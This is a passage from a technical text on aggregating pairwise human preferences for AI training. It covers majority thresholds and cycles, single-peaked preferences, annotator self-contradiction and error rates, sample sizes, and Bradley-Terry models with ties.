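Requiring a larger majority turns some wins into ties even in groups that never had a cycle, and these ties are often not transitive. If A beats B with 62%, B beats C with 58% and A beats C with 64%, the majorities rank A first, B second and C third. Under a 60% requirement, B ties with C, and A still beats both. But if A's majority over C were only 58%, A would beat B while both tied with C. No ranking fits these results, because if A and B both rank equal to C, they must rank equal to each other.

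For large groups without ties, Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi's formulas show how common such results become.

| Required share | Cycle | Undecided pairs that do not fit | Consistent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 93.75% |
| 55% | 1.05% | 17.8% | 81.2% |
| 60% | 0.06% | 30.7% | 69.2% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% |

Raising the required majority from a simple majority to 55% removes about 5 cycles per 100 surveys and introduces about 18 results that don't fit into a ranking. The wins alone are least likely to be transitive when the rule requires just under 54%, where the probability is 90.8%.

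Above two thirds, consistency rises again, reaching 99.4% at a required share of 95%, but only because most results are then three-way ties. Extending the calculation shows that all three pairs are undecided in 25.9% of surveys at two thirds, and these count towards the 63.0% that are consistent. The chance of a complete ranking with no undecided pairs is 15(1 − a)^5 / 16, which falls from 93.75% under simple majority to 55.4% at a required share of 55%, 30.7% at 60% and 12.3% at two thirds.

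How much this matters depends on the purpose of the survey. A committee that only needs an unbeaten option can accept undecided pairs, though several options may then be unbeaten. Someone who wants to publish a ranking, or train a system on it, can't treat undecided pairs as equally good without contradicting some of the wins.

### Options along a line

Sometimes voters' preferences follow a pattern that rules out cycles even under a simple majority. Suppose an office votes on whether to set the heating to 18, 20 or 22 degrees. Everyone has a favourite temperature and likes the others less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite then beats every alternative by simple majority.

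If the three temperatures are A, B and C, the pattern means that nobody ranks B last. One possible cycle includes the steps C beats A and A beats B. Someone with the ranking C, A, B supports both steps, and someone with B, A, C opposes both. Someone with any of the other four rankings supports one step and opposes the other. C's lead over A and A's lead over B therefore add up to at most twice the number of people with the ranking C, A, B. Since nobody has that ranking, the two leads can't both be positive. The same argument, applied to the ranking A, C, B, rules out the cycle in the other direction.

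This argument doesn't require a line. A three-option cycle needs all three of its rotated rankings, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Across those rankings, each option is first once, in the middle once and last once, and the same is true for the opposite cycle. If everyone agrees that one particular option isn't the best of the three, or isn't the worst, or isn't in the middle, one ranking is missing from each set and no cycle can occur.

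This is Amartya Sen's condition of value restriction, which must hold for every group of three options in a longer list. It holds, for example, when everyone ranks a divisive proposal either first or last. *Comments on Sen's Restricted Preferences and Rational Choice* (Haddad, 2021) quotes a summary by Elsholtz and List, who say that Sen's condition is less demanding than single-peakedness and several other known conditions, each of which implies it. They also suggest that Sen's condition is too close to an exact one to leave room for an appealing generalisation.

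In real groups, a few people usually break such a pattern, but the counting argument still works. If 5% of the office ranks 20 degrees last, the two leads add up to at most 10% of the group, so the smaller one is at most 5%. Requiring a lead of more than 5%, which means a share above 52.5%, therefore rules out the cycle. In general, for three options without ties, any required share above 0.5 + e/2 is safe, where e is the fraction of respondents who break the pattern. The designer can estimate e from a pilot that asks people for full rankings, but should allow for sampling error.

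### Single-peaked preferences with ties

Ties can undo this protection, depending on where they occur. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists several ways of extending single-peakedness to rankings with ties, which are all equivalent when nobody ties options. Under Black's version, a person has one favourite and may tie options only if they lie on opposite sides of it, such as 18 and 22 degrees for someone who wants 20. Single-plateaued preferences also allow a tie for first place between neighbouring options. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) explains that majorities are transitive under both versions.

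A third version, "possibly single-peaked", requires only that some way of breaking the ties makes every ranking single-peaked. An example with five people in the same office shows why this isn't enough.

| People | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 1 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 2 | C first, A and B tied | tie | C | C |
| Majority | | A, 2 to 1 | B, 3 to 2 | C, 3 to 2 |

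The last two people want 22 degrees and find 18 and 20 equally unacceptable. If they had to choose and picked the closer temperature, B would beat A by 3 to 2 and win the vote. If they can answer "equal", the result is a cycle. *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy* (2014) reports such a cycle, and *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016) adds that majorities can fail to be transitive when people rank the options within an acceptable range and are indifferent among those outside it. Survey respondents may well answer this way when they care only about the options they would accept.

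In the example, each lead is one fifth of the group, and no possibly single-peaked group can have a cycle of three options in which every lead is larger. The leads of A over B and of C over A add up to at most the number of people who put C first and tie the other two. If every lead is at least k votes, there must be at least 2k such people. They all prefer C to B, so B needs at least 3k other supporters to lead C by k, and the group must have at least 5k people. Requiring a lead of more than a fifth of the group therefore prevents the cycle. If people may hold any ranking, the required lead is more than a third.

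### The 64% rule

Black's result doesn't extend to options that differ in more than one respect, as most do. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a 64% majority eliminates all cycles under two kinds of restriction, one on what each person may prefer and one on how preferences vary across the group. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of options.

In the simplest case, each option is a point in a space whose dimensions are the qualities people care about. Each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The density of the group's ideal points is concave, so it has a single broad hump and no separate clusters.

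For any two options x and y, a straight boundary then separates the people closer to x from those closer to y. When any straight cut divides such a group, the side that doesn't contain the mean ideal point holds at most 63.2% of the people (1 − 1/e, where e is the base of natural logarithms). If at least 64% prefer x to y, the mean is therefore on x's side. A person whose ideal point was at the mean would agree with every result that reaches 64%, so those results can't form a cycle, because one person's ranking by distance can't.

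In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) extended the result to a much wider class of preferences and distributions, and proved that no option can beat the mean voter's favourite under a 64% rule. The argument about the boundary also works if people judge the options by the same qualities and differ only in how much weight they give each one. This may describe annotators who all value accuracy and brevity in a chatbot's reply but disagree on which matters more.

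The assumption about the group is the weaker part. Three equally large camps with rotated rankings, whose ideal points form three clusters instead of one hump, still produce a cycle under a 64% rule. A designer who expects camps, such as supporters of rival parties or speakers of different languages, shouldn't use the rule.

Ties don't break the guarantee if the 64% is measured among all respondents. When people answer "equal" because two options are almost equally close to their ideal, those who prefer x still lie on x's side of the boundary. If they make up more than 64% of the group, the mean must be on that side too. But if only 80% take a side, x needs the support of more than four fifths of them, and if fewer than 64% take a side, neither option can win. Measuring the 64% only among those with a preference avoids this problem but loses the guarantee, because the mean person may be one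 of those who answer "equal". If people instead skip pairs at random, leaving them out hardly changes the shares in a large group, so the rule still works.

### A worked choice

Suppose a designer has three options, expects no ties, and wants a cycle in at most one survey in a thousand. She knows nothing about the pattern of preferences, so she uses the model in which every distribution is equally likely. Setting the chance of a cycle to 0.001 gives

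- (1 − 3a)^5 = 0.016
- 1 − 3a = 0.437
- a = 0.188

For large groups, the required share is 0.5 + 0.188/2, or about 59.4%. With 1,000 respondents, Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi's exact count gives a requirement of 595 supporters. With 100 respondents, requiring 60 supporters still leaves a 0.11% chance of a cycle, so the requirement has to be 61.

| Required share | Cycle | One option beats both others | All three pairs undecided |
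|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 93.8% | 0% |
| 55% | 1.05% | 67.7% | 1.2% |
| 59.4% | 0.10% | 48.5% | 6.6% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 24.7% | 25.9% |

With a required majority of 59.4%, one option beats both others in fewer than half of all surveys. That is twice as often as at two thirds, but about half as often as under simple majority. If she can check for a cycle after the survey and has a fair way to resolve one, simple majority may be the better choice, since a cycle would occur in only one survey in sixteen.

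If respondents may tie and their ties carry over, she should require a lead of 18.8% of the whole group instead of a 59.4% share. This is stricter than necessary, because ties make cycles rarer and make them disappear faster as the required lead grows. If people skip pairs at random and the group is large, she can apply the 59.4% threshold to those who answered each pair.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is an average over all possible groups, so it is a poor guide to a particular group whose members she knows something about. If she has grounds to expect three camps of similar size with rotated rankings, she should require more than two thirds. If only 5% of respondents in a pilot rank the middle option last, a 52.5% majority would be enough, but requiring 55% allows for error in the pilot, since it still works if the true figure is as high as 10%.

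## Collecting enough judgments when annotators disagree

The thresholds so far apply to the preferences of a whole group. A labelling project collects only a sample of answers, and some are mistakes. The number it needs depends partly on why its annotators disagree.

Some disagreement reflects different but stable preferences. One annotator may like detailed replies that another finds wordy, and both would answer the same way next week. Collecting more answers measures this split more precisely but doesn't remove it. Other disagreement is random error, such as misreading a reply or clicking the wrong button, which tends to average out over many answers. Some annotators also answer carelessly or use a different standard for each pair, so their answers can form a cycle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where different users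 rightly want different things, and adds drift, where an annotator's labels change over time.

If each person answers only once, we can't tell whether annotators disagree because their preferences differ or because some of them made mistakes. If 70% choose x, it may be that 70% prefer it and nobody errs, or that everyone prefers it and 30% of the answers are wrong. Asking the same people again helps to tell these cases apart.

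### How often people contradict themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot replies to questions they had asked before. One reply used stored information about the person and the other didn't. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier judgments.

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
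| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Suppose each person has a fixed preference and gives the wrong answer with probability w, independently each time. Two answers then agree with probability (1 − w)² + w², which equals 68% when w is 20%. The same calculation gives a w of 29% for slight preferences and 15% for strong ones. These estimates are rough. Sampling error alone puts the agreement rate between about 57% and 79%, so w could be anywhere from 31% to 12%, and having only ten participants widens the range further. Some of the changed answers may have involved ties rather than reversals.

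The largest recent study of self-contradiction uses ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether the human judgments used to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are preferences at all. They searched two existing datasets for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent.

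In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request to a chatbot was, 240 of 673 such pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, the paper gives 19.9% in its main results and 54.9% in a robustness check that uses the same similarity cutoff but a much larger pool of pairs. The overall rate for PRISM is therefore unclear, but some of the inconsistencies were large. For example, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

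Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which ratings of an identical reply had changed. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference, mostly for greetings and simple facts, and 14 to people constructing a preference while answering, based on what they happened to notice. The classification relies on the researchers' own judgment. It covers only inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show how common either problem is overall.

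Ratings also varied with wording. Three pairs of requests in PluriHarms differed only in wording, yet the two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

But consistent answers don't prove that a question is clear. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass a repeat test while answering different questions. Clearer instructions would help in that case, but collecting more answers wouldn't.

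### Majority labels and consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the details of their simulation suggest the figure is 11.3%. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains 150 prompts, so these are 11.3% and 7.3% of the labels. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

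Some of those flips may be due to chance, because the majority among five annotators can easily go either way on a close question. Comparing two random halves of the annotators would show how many flips are due to chance.

The measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes requests ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, so a careful annotator who separates mild requests from dangerous ones on the same theme may look less consistent than someone who judges mainly by theme.

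This could also affect the study's finding that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. If the measure is sound, inconsistent annotators make the results more permissive as well as noisier. But if it partly reflects rating style, removing the inconsistent annotators replaces one view of harm with another. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the trained model.

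They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 budget. But with 20 repeats and a true agreement rate of 68%, the observed rate can easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to catch someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators by reliability. The average over all annotators is much more precise and gives the designer an estimate of w.

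### What errors do to the threshold

If a share s of the population prefers x and each answer is wrong with probability w, the expected share of answers for x is

w + (1 − 2w)s

| True share for x | Observed if w = 10% | Observed if w = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| 75% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| 80% | 74.0% | 68.0% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

If the error rate w is below one half and errors are equally likely in both directions, the errors pull every share towards 50% without changing which option leads. A population share that exceeds two thirds despite the errors would therefore be even larger without them, so the designer can safely use the two-thirds threshold without knowing the exact value of w.

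Errors make the threshold harder to reach. With an error rate w of 20%, no option can be expected to win more than 80% of the answers, so a rule for five options that requires more than 80% would leave every pair undecided in a large enough sample. A designer who knew w could lower the three-option threshold to 2/3 − w/3, which is 60% when w is 20%. Overestimating w makes this threshold too low, so she should use the low end of the plausible range for w. For the memory study, a w of 12% gives a threshold of 62.7%.

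People who change their minds don't necessarily raise the threshold either. If someone's ranking varies but is consistent at every moment, each ranking supports at most two steps of a three-step cycle, so the average number of steps supported is also at most two. Their recorded answers may form a cycle because they answered the questions at different moments, but the expected shares still stay within the two-thirds limit.

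The limit fails when how people judge depends on which pair they see. Suppose a form always shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A. Anyone who always clicks on the left chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, so everyone with this habit supports the same cycle. If 10 of 100 respondents may give cyclic answers, those 10 cast at most 30 votes for the three steps and the other 90 cast at most 180, so the weakest step can have up to 70 supporters instead of 66.

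In general, if a fraction e may answer in circles, the safe share of all for a cycle of c steps rises from (c − 1)/c to

(c − 1 + e)/c

With e at 10%, the required majority rises from 66.7% to 70% for three options, from 75% to 77.5% for four, and from 90% to 91% for ten. Randomly placing each option on the left or right with equal probability makes the error from the clicking habit symmetric, so this allowance is no longer needed.

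A pilot in which people judge all three pairs can give a rough value for e, but counting the people whose answers form a cycle will usually overstate it. Someone with a consistent ranking who errs independently on each pair with probability w produces a cycle with probability w(1 − w), which is 16% when w is 20%. Unlike cycles that come from a shared habit, these accidental cycles tend to cancel out across people.

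Other biases can change the winner without causing a cycle. For example, annotators who always favour the longer reply rank the replies consistently by length. Neither a higher threshold nor a larger sample corrects this bias.

### When different people answer different pairs

If every sampled respondent judges every pair consistently, the counting argument holds for the sample as well as for the population. But almost no election or survey records a full ranking or a full set of comparisons for each voter, as Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002) point out in *On the model dependence of majority preference relations*.

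Preference data for AI systems are often even sparser. In the memory study, participants judged replies to their own questions, so nobody else judged the same pair. When different people judge each pair, the combined judgments can form cycles even if each person's preferences are consistent.

When annotators are evenly split on every pair and each pair is judged by a separate, odd-sized sample, every pattern of wins is equally likely, and three options form a cycle one time in four. Tsetlin and colleagues count the patterns for longer lists. With m options there are 2^(m(m − 1)/2) patterns, of which m! follow a ranking. For four options, 24 of 64 patterns follow a ranking, so at least one cycle appears 62.5% of the time. For five options, the figure is 88.3%.

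*A statistical mechanics model for the emergence of consensus* uses the same count to make a naive estimate of the chance that ordinary majority voting gives a consistent result. The true chance is higher because each voter's ranking is consistent.

A high threshold doesn't help if each pair gets only one judgment, because every winner then has 100% of the expressed answers. With five separate judgments per pair, a rule that requires more than two thirds needs four votes out of five. If the population is evenly split on all three pairs, all three results still reach that level and form a cycle in 1.3% of surveys.

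Large samples don't remove the problem if the population is close to the threshold. When the population splits evenly among three rotated rankings, each step of the cycle has exactly two thirds support. If a separate sample judges each pair, each sample has about an even chance of showing more than two thirds support, so all three do in about one survey in eight. The designer needs enough answers to be confident that the population's share, and not just the sample's, exceeds the threshold.

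### How many answers are enough

Suppose N people state a preference on a pair and a share s of them choose x. In the usual normal approximation, the one-sided 95% lower limit for the population's share is

s − 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/N)

With an observed share of 75%, the limit exceeds two thirds once N reaches 74. To be 95% confident about three pairs at once, the designer can divide the 5% risk equally among them. This raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.128 and the requirement to 123 answers per pair.

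| Observed share | Lower limit must exceed | Answers for one pair | Answers per pair for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66.7% | 512 | 856 |
| 75% | 66.7% | 74 | 123 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 25 | 41 |
| 55% | 50% | 268 | 449 |
| 60% | 50% | 65 | 109 |

The larger number is needed only to claim that all three majorities are real. In any possible cycle, at least one step has a population share of two thirds or less. The survey can report that cycle only if this step passes its test by mistake, which happens at most about 5% of the time. A designer who only wants to avoid reporting a cycle can therefore test each pair separately.

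The approximation understates how many answers are needed. An exact binomial test needs roughly 100 instead of 74, and 155 instead of 123. These counts also assume that 75% is the observed share. If 75% is the true share, the observed share falls below it about half the time, so a designer with 74 answers has only an even chance of passing. She needs about 167 for an 80% chance.

Errors increase the number of answers needed by much more. If 80% of people prefer x and nobody errs, 25 answers are typically enough to put the limit above two thirds. If the error rate w is 20%, the expected share of answers favoring x is 68%, and about 3,300 answers are needed. Lowering the threshold to 60% reduces this to 92, but this works only if the designer is sure of w. For a close pair under simple majority, a w of 20% shrinks the lead to three fifths of its true size and nearly triples the number of answers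 needed.

Several judgments from one person usually tell us less about an average preference than the same number from different people. The memory study kept 821 judgments from 87 participants, or about nine each. If two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 821 give about as much information about the average as 445 independent judgments. Recruiting more people is usually better than asking the same people for more judgments, except for repeats that check their consistency.

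A sample's majorities can be consistent but wrong even when nobody makes a mistake. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) treated real election surveys, each covering three parties or candidates, as populations. They drew 10,000 random samples of each size and checked how often the sample's majorities matched those of the full survey.

| Survey | Sample size | Correct winner | Correct order |
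|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | 5 | 63% | 29% |
| United States, 1996 | 20 | 86% | 58% |
| United States, 1996 | 101 | over 99% | 92% |
| West Germany, 1976 | 500 | 66% | 65% |
| West Germany, 1976 | 2,000 | 81% | 81% |
| French Communists, 1988 | 9 | 100% | 95% |

Cycles were rare at every sample size, and a wrong order was always more likely. *Behavioral Social Choice*, by Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, draws the same conclusion from a wider set of data. Nine French Communists were enough because they mostly agreed. The German figures are about what a 51-to-49 split on one pair would produce, and even 2,000 people often put such a pair in the wrong order.

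Tsetlin and Regenwetter (2003), in *On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations*, derive upper and lower limits on the chance of such mistakes. A simple upper limit is the sum of the chances of getting each pair wrong. If these are 1%, 2% and 5%, the chance of any error in the order is at most 8%, and most of that risk comes from the closest pairs. A project with a fixed budget should therefore collect more answers on close pairs, but only if the order of those options matters. It should also choose its stopping rule in advance, because stopping as soon as a pair passes the test makes false wins more likely.

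### What ties and skipped answers cost

Only people who take a side count towards the 74 answers. If the expressed rate is 80%, the project must show the pair to 93 people, and if it is 60%, to 124. Ties and skips can also raise the threshold itself, which adds far more to the number of people needed. The next table assumes three options, an expressed rate of 80%, and a share of 75% among those who take a side.

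| Third answer | Threshold | Preferences needed | People to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties that carry over | 66.7% | 74 | 93 |
| Ties that may not carry over | 70.8% | 293 | 367 |
| Skipped comparisons | 83.3% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

These figures treat the expressed rate as known. The 70.8% threshold is equivalent to requiring a lead of more than a third of everyone asked. Testing that lead directly, with the expressed rate estimated from the same answers, takes 390 people instead of 367. Allowing for people who answer in circles also increases the number of answers needed. If nobody ties but 10% of people answer in circles (e = 10%), the threshold is 70%, and an observed share of 75% needs 203 answers instead of 74.

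In the last row, 75% of the 80% who took a side is 60% of everyone, which falls short of two thirds no matter how many people the project asks. But if people skip at random, the designer can treat the expressed answers as a smaller sample of the whole population, so the threshold returns to two thirds and 93 people are enough again. Whether people skip at random therefore matters more than how many answers they skip.

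### Do people who abstain differ?

Direct evidence is scarce because researchers rarely learn what abstainers would have chosen. The line experiment described earlier comes closest to providing it. Leaving out its ties made the preference for the longer line look slightly stronger than it did under forced choice.

People who abstain may also differ in temperament, like the indecisive people who postponed their choices in the headset experiments. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. These findings make it hard to assume that people abstain at random, though they don't show which option the abstainers in a particular project favour.

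A designer can calculate how much selective abstention would change a majority. Suppose 75% of the expressed answers favour x, which is odds of 3 to 1. If x's supporters answered 90% of the time and its opponents only 60%, supporters were 1.5 times as likely to appear in the data. Dividing the observed odds by 1.5 gives true odds of 2 to 1, so x's support is exactly two thirds and no longer exceeds that threshold.

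The most cautious method counts every missing answer against x. If 30% of people abstain and x gets 75% of the expressed answers, x's true share of everyone lies between 52.5% and 82.5%. Apart from sampling error, this guarantees x a majority of everyone, but not two thirds. At 75% expressed support, x is guaranteed more than two thirds only if at least 89% of people answer.

A better solution is to take a random sample of the skipped questions, say a tenth, and ask the people who skipped them which option they would pick if they had to. If their answers resemble everyone else's, it is reasonable to leave out the remaining skips. If they don't, the designer can weight the follow-up answers to represent all the skips. The follow-up should still include a "cannot judge" button.

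### Dropping ties and contested items

Many projects clean their data by removing ties and close calls. The memory study recorded 673 preferences and 148 ties, but used only the 291 "much better" answers to train and test its model of what users prefer. This was sensible because slight preferences were much less stable. But those 291 answers are only 35% of the judgments, and the model's 72.8% accuracy on them doesn't measure how well it would do on the other 65%. On strong preferences, that accuracy is close to the 73.9% of cases in which people agreed with their own earlier answer.

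Dropping ties can turn a plurality into a majority. When the study's chatbots used personal information aggressively, people preferred the reply without it 49.3% of the time and the personalised reply 34.6% of the time. Excluding ties raises the first figure to 58.8%, but this is a majority only of the judgments that favoured one reply over the other.

Removing items with low agreement can also make an evenly split preference look like a strong one. Suppose five annotators judge each pair, and only pairs on which at least four agree are kept. If annotators in general are evenly split on a pair, it still passes this filter 37.5% of the time, and then one option appears to have at least 80% support. These false majorities can also form cycles. If annotators are evenly split on all three pairs among three items, separate groups of five judge each pair, and all three pairs pass, the results form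 a cycle one time in four.

Filtering out pairs with low agreement can also hide a real cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows that when each annotator is consistent but their majority preferences form a cycle, the scores a reward model learns depend on which pairs are in the data. Suppose 38% of annotators rank three options A, B, C, 32% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with 68%, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 62%. A filter that requires 65% agreement removes only the last result. The other two suggest the ranking A, B, C, even though 62% of the annotators prefer C to A.

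A project that wants to train only on clear preferences should therefore keep the pairs it filters out and record why. It can then send the pairs that passed to new annotators and estimate agreement from the new answers alone, so that chance agreement in the first round doesn't inflate the estimate.

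## Fitting a rating model with a tie category

A threshold rule decides each pair using only the answers about that pair. A rating model gives every option one score, with the scores chosen to make all the collected answers as probable as possible. It can rank options that nobody has compared directly, but it can't represent a cycle.

The most common rating model is the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the Elo ratings used in chess. Each option has a strength π, and

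P(x wins) = π_x / (π_x + π_y)

An option with strength 2 wins two thirds of its comparisons with an option of strength 1. The logarithm of the strength is the option's score. The model assigns no probability to ties, so an analyst with ties in the data has to drop them, convert them into wins, or add a third outcome.

### Two models with ties

Rao and Kupper added a third outcome in 1967 by assuming that judges can't perceive very small differences. In their model,

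P(x wins) = π_x / (π_x + νπ_y)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(x wins) × P(y wins)

A judge senses the difference between two scores with some random error, and answers "equal" if the sensed difference is smaller than log ν. This is the coffee drinker's threshold with noise added. If ν is 1, the threshold is zero and no judge answers "equal".

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, he wanted the ratio of x's wins to y's wins to equal the ratio of their strengths, which isn't true of Rao and Kupper's model. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This gives

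P(x wins) = π_x / (π_x + π_y + ν√(π_xπ_y))

P(tie) = ν√(π_xπ_y) / (π_x + π_y + ν√(π_xπ_y))

Here ties disappear when ν is 0. Some papers, including the one by Chen and colleagues, write 2ν instead of ν, so their values of ν are half as large.

In both models, ν sets the probability that two equally strong options tie, which is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) for Rao and Kupper and ν/(ν + 2) for Davidson. The next table uses ν = 3 for Rao and Kupper and ν = 2 for Davidson, so that this probability is one half in each.

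| Strength of x relative to y | Rao and Kupper: win, tie, lose | Davidson: win, tie, lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 40%, 46%, 14% | 34%, 49%, 17% |
| 4 | 57%, 35%, 8% | 44%, 44%, 11% |

Ties in these models need not be transitive. If options A, B and C have strengths 1, 2 and 4, Rao and Kupper's model can make "equal" the most likely answer for A against B and for B against C, but a preference for C the most likely answer for A against C.

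### What each method does with the same ties

With a single pair, we can solve both models by hand. If a respondents prefer x, b prefer y and t report a tie, Davidson's strength ratio is a/b, and Rao and Kupper's is the square root of a(a + t) / (b(b + t)). *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three simpler treatments: drop ties, give each side half a win, or give each side a full win. Here are the results of all five methods for the earlier pair, with 40 for x, 25 for y and 35 ties.

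| Treatment | Calculation | Strength of x relative to y |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 40 / 25 | 1.60 |
| Davidson | 40 / 25 | 1.60 |
| Rao and Kupper | √(40 × 75 / (25 × 60)) | 1.41 |
| Half a win each | 57.5 / 42.5 | 1.35 |
| A full win each | 75 / 60 | 1.25 |

Duffy and Smith's line experiment allows a rough check. A good treatment of ties should produce roughly the same odds from the answers people gave with the tie button as from those they gave without it.

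| Difference | Odds under forced choice | Drop ties, or Davidson | Rao and Kupper | Half a win each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 11 pixels | 5.7 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 20 pixels | 27 | 58 | 27 | 21 |
| All 12 pairs | 3.20 | 3.83 | 3.20 | 3.11 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the longer line's advantage. Rao and Kupper's model and counting each tie as half a win for each line both come close to the actual advantage, and the data are too noisy to choose between them. The lines always differed in length, so a tie meant that someone had missed a real difference, as Rao and Kupper assumed. Ties may behave differently when two essays are equally good.

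*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* also found that, for ranking machine-learning algorithms, Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than the simpler treatments of ties, a result it calls unexpected. But measures of fit can be compared only when the models predict the same data, and predicting wins, losses and ties is harder than predicting only wins and losses.

With several pairs, Davidson's model no longer gives the same strengths as dropping ties, because it treats frequent ties between two options as evidence that their strengths are close. Its equations count each tie as half a win for each option. So if every pair gets the same number of answers, the model ranks options by their wins plus half their ties.

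Rao and Kupper's model can give a different order from Davidson's. Suppose A beats C by 80 to 20, B beats C by 60 to 0 with 40 ties, and A and B split the 100 answers between them evenly. If a tie is worth half a point, A and B each have 80 points against C, so Davidson's model rates them equal. Rao and Kupper's model rates A higher.

All of this applies only to "equal" answers. An analyst should leave "cannot say" answers out of the fit, for the reasons given under answer formats.

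### Why the scores never form a cycle

All three models predict that A beats B more often than it loses to B exactly when A's score is higher. If A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, so the fitted results always form a ranking, possibly with equal scores, whatever answers went in. The models also assume that A's predicted winning margin over C is at least as large as A's over B or B's over C. Because the models assume this consistency, a consistent fitted ranking is not evidence that the answers were consistent.

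The three respondents with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce a real cycle. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. If the survey shows every pair equally often, each option wins half of its comparisons overall, so the fitted scores are equal. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair splits 2 to 1. Three options that everyone likes equally would also get equal scores.

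If the survey shows some pairs more often than others, the model produces a ranking. Throughout the next table, two thirds of respondents prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, while only the number of answers per pair changes.

| Answers on A–B, B–C and C–A | Fitted order | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|
| 300, 300, 300 | all equal | 50% |
| 300, 300, 150 | A, B, C | 58% |
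| 300, 300, 30 | A, B, C | 74% |
| 300, 300, 0 | A, B, C | 80% |
| 150, 300, 300 | B, C, A | 46% |

The true share preferring A to C is 33% in every row. Showing a pair less often gives it less weight in the fit, so the fitted order follows the other two pairs. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same proportions gives the same false ranking with much smaller error margins. A designer who uses a rating model should therefore show all pairs equally often where possible, or at least report how often each pair appeared.

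### The link to the Borda count

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a respondent ranks below it. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. An option's total is therefore the number of pairwise comparisons it wins.

The Bradley-Terry model fits best when the number of wins it predicts for each option equals the number observed. If every pair gets the same number of answers from the same population, an option with more wins must have a higher score, so the fitted order is the Borda order. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove this for reward models in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* and credit the connection to Siththaranjan and others (2024). With ties, Davidson's model gives the same order as a Borda count that awards half a point for each tie.

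Condorcet's second example was a cycle in which A won 33 + 25 = 58 comparisons, B won 27 + 42 = 69 and C won 18 + 35 = 53. The model therefore ranks them B, A, C, which contradicts the majorities for A over B and for C over A.

The model's ranking can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose 51 people rank three options A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. Option A beats each of the others by 51 to 49, but B wins 149 comparisons in total and A only 102, so the model puts B first. That may be reasonable, since nobody ranks B last and 49 people rank A last, but it is a poor basis for claiming that most people prefer B.

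### Testing the fit on three options

We can test the Bradley-Terry model on any three options. The log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, because each is a difference between two scores and the scores cancel. Dong and colleagues call this total the cycle sum. When each step of a cycle has two-thirds support, the cycle sum is 3 × log 2, or 2.08, so no set of scores can fit.

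For Condorcet's second example, the calculation is

log(33/27) + log(42/18) + log(35/25) = 0.20 + 0.85 + 0.34 = 1.38

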